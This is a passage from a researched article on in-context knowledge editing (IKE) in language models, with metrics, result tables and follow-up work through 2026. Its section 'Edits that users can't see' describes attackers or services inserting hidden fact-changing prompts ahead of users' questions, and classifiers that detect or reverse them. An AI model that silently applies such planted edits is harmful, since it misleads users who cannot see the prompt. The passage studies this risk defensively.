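An edit can also spill over to other questions about the same subject. Once Bussotti plays jazz, "jazz" may become a likelier answer to questions about Bussotti that have nothing to do with music. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues used a score that Qingxiu Dong, a co-author of IKE, had introduced with others in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models* (2022):

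$$\text{CKA} = \frac{P(o^{*} \mid s^{*}, r^{*})}{\text{average over } r' \text{ of } P(o^{*} \mid s^{*}, r')}$$

Here *s*∗ is the subject, *o*∗ the new answer, *r*∗ the relation that the edit changes (what Bussotti plays) and *r*′ any of several other relations. A high score means the new answer is likely for the edited relation and unlikely for the others. Edits that score below a threshold count as failures.

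| Method | Average CKA | Below 1.0 | Below 1.1 | Old answers "forgotten" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.8 | 0.6% | 19.5% | 94.1% |
| ROME | 1.7 | 0.4% | 24.1% | 99.3% |
| New fact alone | 2.3 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 64.1% |
| IKE | 2.1 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 50.5% |

Both kinds of prompt do far better than fine-tuning and ROME at the 1.1 threshold. But prompting with the new fact alone slightly beats IKE on two of the three CKA measures, so the demonstrations don't seem to help here. This makes sense because the retain demonstrations are about other subjects, and nothing in the prompt shows the model how to handle a different question about the subject of the new fact. Small differences in CKA may not mean much, though. According to the 2022 paper, the score is easily biased when there are few contrasting prompts, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how many they used.

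The forgetting figures are harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues count an old answer as forgotten if its probability on the edited question falls by more than half. By this measure, 99.3% of old answers are forgotten with ROME and 50.5% with IKE. They acknowledge that forgetting isn't always bad. An old answer should go if it was an error, but a model updated with a new president should still be able to answer who held the office in 2017.

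However, "forgetting" means different things for the two methods. ROME makes the old answer less likely in every later conversation, while with IKE the old answer returns in full once the prompt is gone. The 50.5% measures how strongly the prompt overrides what the model learned in training, so a lower figure could just as well indicate a weaker edit. The old answer can also return while the edit is still in the prompt. In *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024), researchers tuned special inputs that made several models ignore IKE edits, and recovered the original answers for more than 80% of the edits. IKE is also limited as a way to remove private or dangerous information because, as *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, it changes the input and not the parameters.

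The test with dated facts has a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues took 2,067 facts about people's sports teams, positions and employers, such as Tom Brady playing for New England in 2019 and Tampa Bay in 2020. They added the facts about each person in order of date, then measured how much of the oldest answer's probability remained from just after they had added it. IKE retained 88.0% of that probability and ROME 0.08%. But IKE's prompt still contained the oldest fact, with its date, so the model only had to find it there, while ROME had to fit each new fact into the same layer. The result is good evidence that keeping a written list of changes is more practical than repeatedly rewriting parameters, but it is weak evidence about what the model remembers.

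### The paper's views and stated limits

Zheng and colleagues say the most important advantage of in-context learning is that it offers "an interpretable way for humans to calibrate" what models do. Anyone who can see an IKE prompt can read which fact someone has changed, whereas a ROME edit changes millions of numbers. The paper has no experiment on whether this helps people find or correct mistakes. Readability also doesn't help people who can't see the prompt, and *How to Make LLMs Forget* warns that malicious edits of this kind may be invisible to end users.

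Zheng and colleagues list four limitations. They studied only facts, not other kinds of knowledge such as common sense. The longer prompts need more computation. Real-world use is still far off, partly because a prompt has room for only so many edits. They suggest keeping the edits in an external memory and retrieving the relevant one for each question, but did not test this. The last limitation is that nobody knows exactly how in-context learning works, and that modifying a model's knowledge may carry risks, which they don't specify.

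## A checker for mathematical reasoning and later tests of IKE, 2024 to 2026

After IKE, Zheng was fifth author of *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), a paper on checking a language model's mathematics. Chang's group worked on it with researchers at Alibaba and elsewhere, and first posted it in June 2024. As of September 2026, it was the latest paper on Zheng's ACL Anthology page. By then, other researchers had begun testing IKE and similar methods in ways the IKE paper had not.

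### Math-Minos

A verifier is a model that scores solutions written by another model. It can pick the best of many attempts or supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Verifiers usually learn from solutions or steps labeled right or wrong, but these labels don't distinguish arithmetic errors from logical ones.

Gao and colleagues trained their verifier, Math-Minos, in two stages. They first trained it to explain what is right or wrong in each step of a solution, using 30,000 examples written by GPT-4. They included the correct labels in GPT-4's prompt because, without them, it judged only 59.7% of steps correctly on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. They then used ordinary training on right and wrong labels so that Math-Minos could give a score without writing anything.

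They then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The 2024 figures are the percentages of problems solved in GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 harder ones.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| With an ordinary verifier | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| With Math-Minos | 83.6 | 32.8 |

The gains over the ordinary verifier are small. On MATH500, the 1.5-point gain is seven or eight problems. Math-Minos was also trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain is due to the explanations.

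### What follows from an edit

A new fact often changes other facts. If Lionel Messi joins a new team, he may also play in a new league and live in a new country. Zheng and colleagues gave a few examples of IKE handling such consequences but did not measure how often it succeeds.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests how an edit affects related facts. It has 4,000 edits, with questions about facts up to two steps away from the edited one. For instance, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, that person should now have Prince as a sibling too, and Prince's mother should stay the same.

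Their prompt was much simpler than IKE's. It was a single sentence that began with "Imagine that" and stated the new fact, with no demonstrations. On average it beat ROME by more than 10 points on the GPT-NeoX model and by 29 on LLaMA. It did worst on questions about logical consequences. GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90% on the three parts of the benchmark, but only 31% to 69% on these questions.

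These scores cover only edits after which the model wrote the new answer when asked directly. On GPT-2 and GPT-J, the "Imagine that" prompt left at most 20% of the edits to test, so Cohen and colleagues dropped those models. In the IKE paper, stating the new fact alone had an efficacy of 99.7 on GPT-J. These results can both be right because efficacy compares only the probabilities of the old and new answers, and a third answer may be more probable than either.

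IKE's own efficacy score of 100 shows only that the new answer became more probable than the old one. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter test, in which the new answer must be the model's top choice. IKE still scored 92% on GPT-2 XL and 98% on LLaMA-3.

They mainly wanted to know whether an edit also works backward. If an edit makes Paris the capital of England, the edited model should answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of England. These are the results for LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters, from a later revision of the paper. AlphaEdit is a newer method that changes the model's parameters, and WISE stores edits in additional ones.

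| Method | Edited question | Reworded | Unrelated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.69 | 92.71 | 53.60 | 0.24 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45 | 91.41 | 77.31 | 0.88 |
| WISE | 98.58 | 89.82 | 99.98 | 4.08 |
| IKE | 97.99 | 93.45 | 88.73 | 51.78 |

IKE has a very large lead on reversed questions, but it also has an advantage because the new fact is in the prompt and the model only has to read it the other way round. The lead is therefore less surprising than it might be, and the failures are more informative.

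Nearly half the time, the model could not use a fact given in its prompt. In most of these cases, it gave the answer it had learned in training. For example, after an edit that made Hoagy Carmichael the songwriter of "Tainted Love", it still named Ed Cobb. Xu and colleagues also asked yes-or-no versions of the reversed questions. IKE got 77% of those right, but this is weaker evidence because the right answer was always "yes".

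Other questions require combining several facts. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested these in *MQuAKE*. For example, they changed a model's answer for the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, then asked who is married to the prime minister. GPT-J answered 40.5% of such multi-step questions before any edits. After editing with ROME, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the multi-step questions. The study did not include IKE as a baseline.

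For made-up facts, it is often unclear what should follow. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, analyze this problem formally. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo. A model could conclude that the tower is now in Japan or that Tokyo is now in France, and the edit doesn't settle which. Let *E* be the edit, *A* the old facts that are assumed to stay true, and *B* everything that follows from a set of facts. The edit's consequences are then

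$$B(A \cup E)$$

If *A* is empty, almost nothing follows except the edit itself. If *A* includes every old fact that doesn't directly contradict the edit, it includes both "Tokyo is in Japan" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France", which together with the edit produce a contradiction. Benchmarks that score the consequences of false facts depend on a choice of *A*, which is usually unstated. Liu and colleagues suggest describing an event that explains each change, which makes it clearer what else should change.

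### Many edits at once

Zheng and colleagues had warned that a prompt has room for only a limited number of edits. Liu and colleagues tested this by putting 1, 10 or 59 event descriptions into the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, without demonstrations. No more than 59 would fit. They compared this with their own method, Self-Edit, which fine-tunes the model on questions and answers that it generates from the descriptions. An automatic measure scored the agreement between the model's text and the edits from 0 to 1.

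| Edits | Unedited model | Descriptions in the prompt | Self-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.324 | 0.726 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.318 | 0.626 | 0.507 |
| 59 | 0.304 | 0.426 | 0.502 |

With 59 edits, the prompt had lost about 70% of its advantage over the unedited model. When the test used questions instead of unfinished text, the prompt's score fell from 0.739 to 0.495, again ending below Self-Edit. The limitation is real and goes beyond a lack of room, since the score had already dropped at 10 edits. IKE itself would run out of room sooner, because each fact comes with up to 32 demonstrations. A longer maximum input would fit more edits, but it wouldn't necessarily help the model find the right one.

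Zhong and colleagues built a retrieval memory of the kind that Zheng and colleagues had proposed, called MeLLo, and posted it in the same month as the IKE paper. It leaves the model's parameters alone and answers a multi-step question as follows:

1. The model writes the first simple question it needs to answer, such as who the British prime minister is.
2. It drafts an answer from what it learned in training.
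3. A separate retrieval program finds the stored edit closest in meaning to the simple question.
4. The model checks whether the edit contradicts the draft, and if so uses the edit instead.
5. It goes on to the next simple question until it reaches a final answer.

With GPT-3.5, MeLLo correctly answered 52.1% of the questions about made-up facts when the memory held the edits for one question at a time. Accuracy fell to 35.3% with the edits for 100 questions and 30.9% with those for 3,000. On questions about real changes, such as new heads of government, it fell much less, from 91.1% to 85.5% with 1,868 edits. One likely reason is that each question about real changes involves only one edit, while those about made-up facts can involve up to four, and MeLLo has to retrieve them all.

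The memory therefore solves the problem of limited space in the prompt and, for simple questions, most of the problem of handling many edits. However, retrieval becomes a new source of errors. Later work has kept the basic design. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) stores each edit with the simple question it answers.

### From the prompt into the parameters

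Context distillation is another way to avoid long prompts. It trains the model to answer without a prompt as it would have answered with one. It was the main subject of the 2022 paper whose appendix anticipated IKE.

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, apply this to knowledge editing. One reason that ordinary fine-tuning overfits is that it pushes the model to give the new answer a probability of 1. Their method adds a second goal. Let *q* be the question, *c* a short text stating the new fact, *x* the model's output and *θ* its parameters. Training minimizes

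$$L = L_{\text{FT}} + \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta}(x \mid c, q) \,\|\, p_{\theta}(x \mid q)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second measures how much the model's output with the text *c* differs from its output without it. The constant *λ* sets the balance between them and was 1 in the main tests. At each step, the model generates text with *c* in its prompt, and training makes that text more likely without *c*. The target changes during training because the model that generates it is changing.

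The method, tested with a LLaMA-2 model on recent facts from Wikidata, got every edited question right. It scored 61.0 on reworded and logically related questions, compared with 59.3 for the best fine-tuning baseline and 36.6 for ROME. On unrelated questions it scored 46.4, compared with 41.5 for the fine-tuning baseline and 30.4 for ROME.

It is less clear that the text *c* is responsible for the improvement. On another dataset, Qi and colleagues tested a version with a fixed target and no *c*. It scored 53.8 on related questions, compared with 55.5 for the full method, but 65.6 on unrelated ones, compared with 57.0. The full method's main advantage on that dataset was more natural text, as measured by perplexity.

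They did not compare it with IKE. They argue that methods like IKE become inefficient as knowledge accumulates, since the model always needs the extra text. This argument matches two of the limitations that Zheng and colleagues listed. To show that their method copes better, they made more than a thousand edits in a row. But they tested each edit only right after making it, so the experiment shows that the model kept working without showing whether it retained the earlier edits. Edits made by training also lack the readability that Zheng and colleagues valued, and they can't be undone by deleting a sentence.

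### Edits that users can't see

One risk of editing by prompt is that a company or an attacker could add an IKE prompt to a user's question before it reaches the model.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes classifiers that detect edits to a model's parameters from its internal signals and output probabilities, across two models and four editing methods. *How to Make LLMs Forget* extends this to IKE, using only the probabilities of the ten most likely next words or word pieces, which some commercial services reveal. A simple classifier trained on these probabilities reached an F1 between 83 and 86 on three models.

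This result is weaker than it sounds, because the unedited prompts in the test contained only a question, while the edited ones had the new fact and dozens of demonstrations before the question. The classifier may have learned to recognize long prompts of examples rather than false facts, and many honest services also add text to a user's question. On Llama 3.1, the reported precision and recall also imply that the classifier flagged about 21% of the unedited prompts. At that rate, if one prompt in 100 were edited, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

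The same paper's method for reversing edits recovered most of the original answers, but the special inputs that worked best are vectors that match no real word, and only someone with access to the model's internals can add them. They also changed 9% to 15% of the answers to unedited questions. Inputs made of existing vocabulary would be easier to use, but they almost never worked on Llama 3.1. Users therefore depend on the service running the model to reverse edits, which is little help if the service made them.

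The experiments show that IKE edits are shallow. After editing, more than 60% of the original answers were still among GPT-J's ten most likely answers.

### IKE as a baseline in 2026

By 2026, IKE had become a standard baseline for newer methods. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own system, CoT2Edit, and several others. CoT2Edit trains a model once to reason step by step about edits. It then retrieves the stored edit most similar to each question and puts it in the prompt, so new facts need no further training. EditCoT, another recent method, also gives the model reasoning about the new fact.

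The table shows results for LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters. The first three columns are for CounterFact, and the last is for a version that presents the new facts as ordinary prose.

| Method | Edited question | Reworded | Neighboring | Facts in prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 90.36 | 74.33 | 52.17 | 74.97 |
| AlphaEdit | 92.35 | 81.78 | 67.88 | 0 |
| EditCoT | 90.16 | 87.22 | 80.18 | 84.64 |
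| CoT2Edit | 93.57 | 89.54 | 93.58 | 93.64 |

IKE is still close on the edited question but well behind on the other two CounterFact measures. Its scores are also much lower than those Xu and colleagues found on the same model, which were 93 on reworded questions and 89 on unrelated ones. The datasets differ, and Xu and colleagues made one edit at a time while Fu and colleagues made thousands. IKE may also depend heavily on having suitable demonstrations. *How to Make LLMs Forget* used only CounterFact because IKE needs examples with the same relation as the edited fact, which are hard to find in other datasets.

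Prompting has kept a clear advantage over changing parameters when the facts are in prose. IKE scored 75, while AlphaEdit, ROME and MEMIT, an extension of ROME for many edits, all scored 0. According to Fu and colleagues, these three methods can only take facts in a fixed form of subject, relation and object. IKE also scored 75 in the small test with Wikipedia passages in 2023, which suggests that the earlier result was not due to chance.

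On MQuAKE, IKE scored 86.6 for the edited facts and 65.4 on a second measure that appears to cover the multi-step questions. AlphaEdit scored 97.1 and 73.6. These figures can't be compared with the 2023 results, since even ROME scored 60.4 on the second measure here. CoT2Edit has an advantage on MQuAKE because its training data included 2,000 of the benchmark's entries.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied only facts, and IKE does badly on a test of changing a model's sentiment. It scored 41.2 after 1,000 edits and 29.3 after 10,000, while AlphaEdit fell from 76.1 to 53.1. IKE's longer prompts, another limitation they stated, seem to slow it only modestly. In a timing test with ten edits, IKE took about 10% longer than ROME to answer, but ROME took over 120 times as long to make the edits as IKE took in total.

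CoT2Edit also retrieves facts from a memory, but without its special training it scored 55.1 on the edited questions and 50.5 on the reworded ones, well below IKE. A model apparently has to learn how to use a retrieved fact, either from demonstrations in the prompt or from training. Training works better in these tests, but it requires access to the model's parameters.
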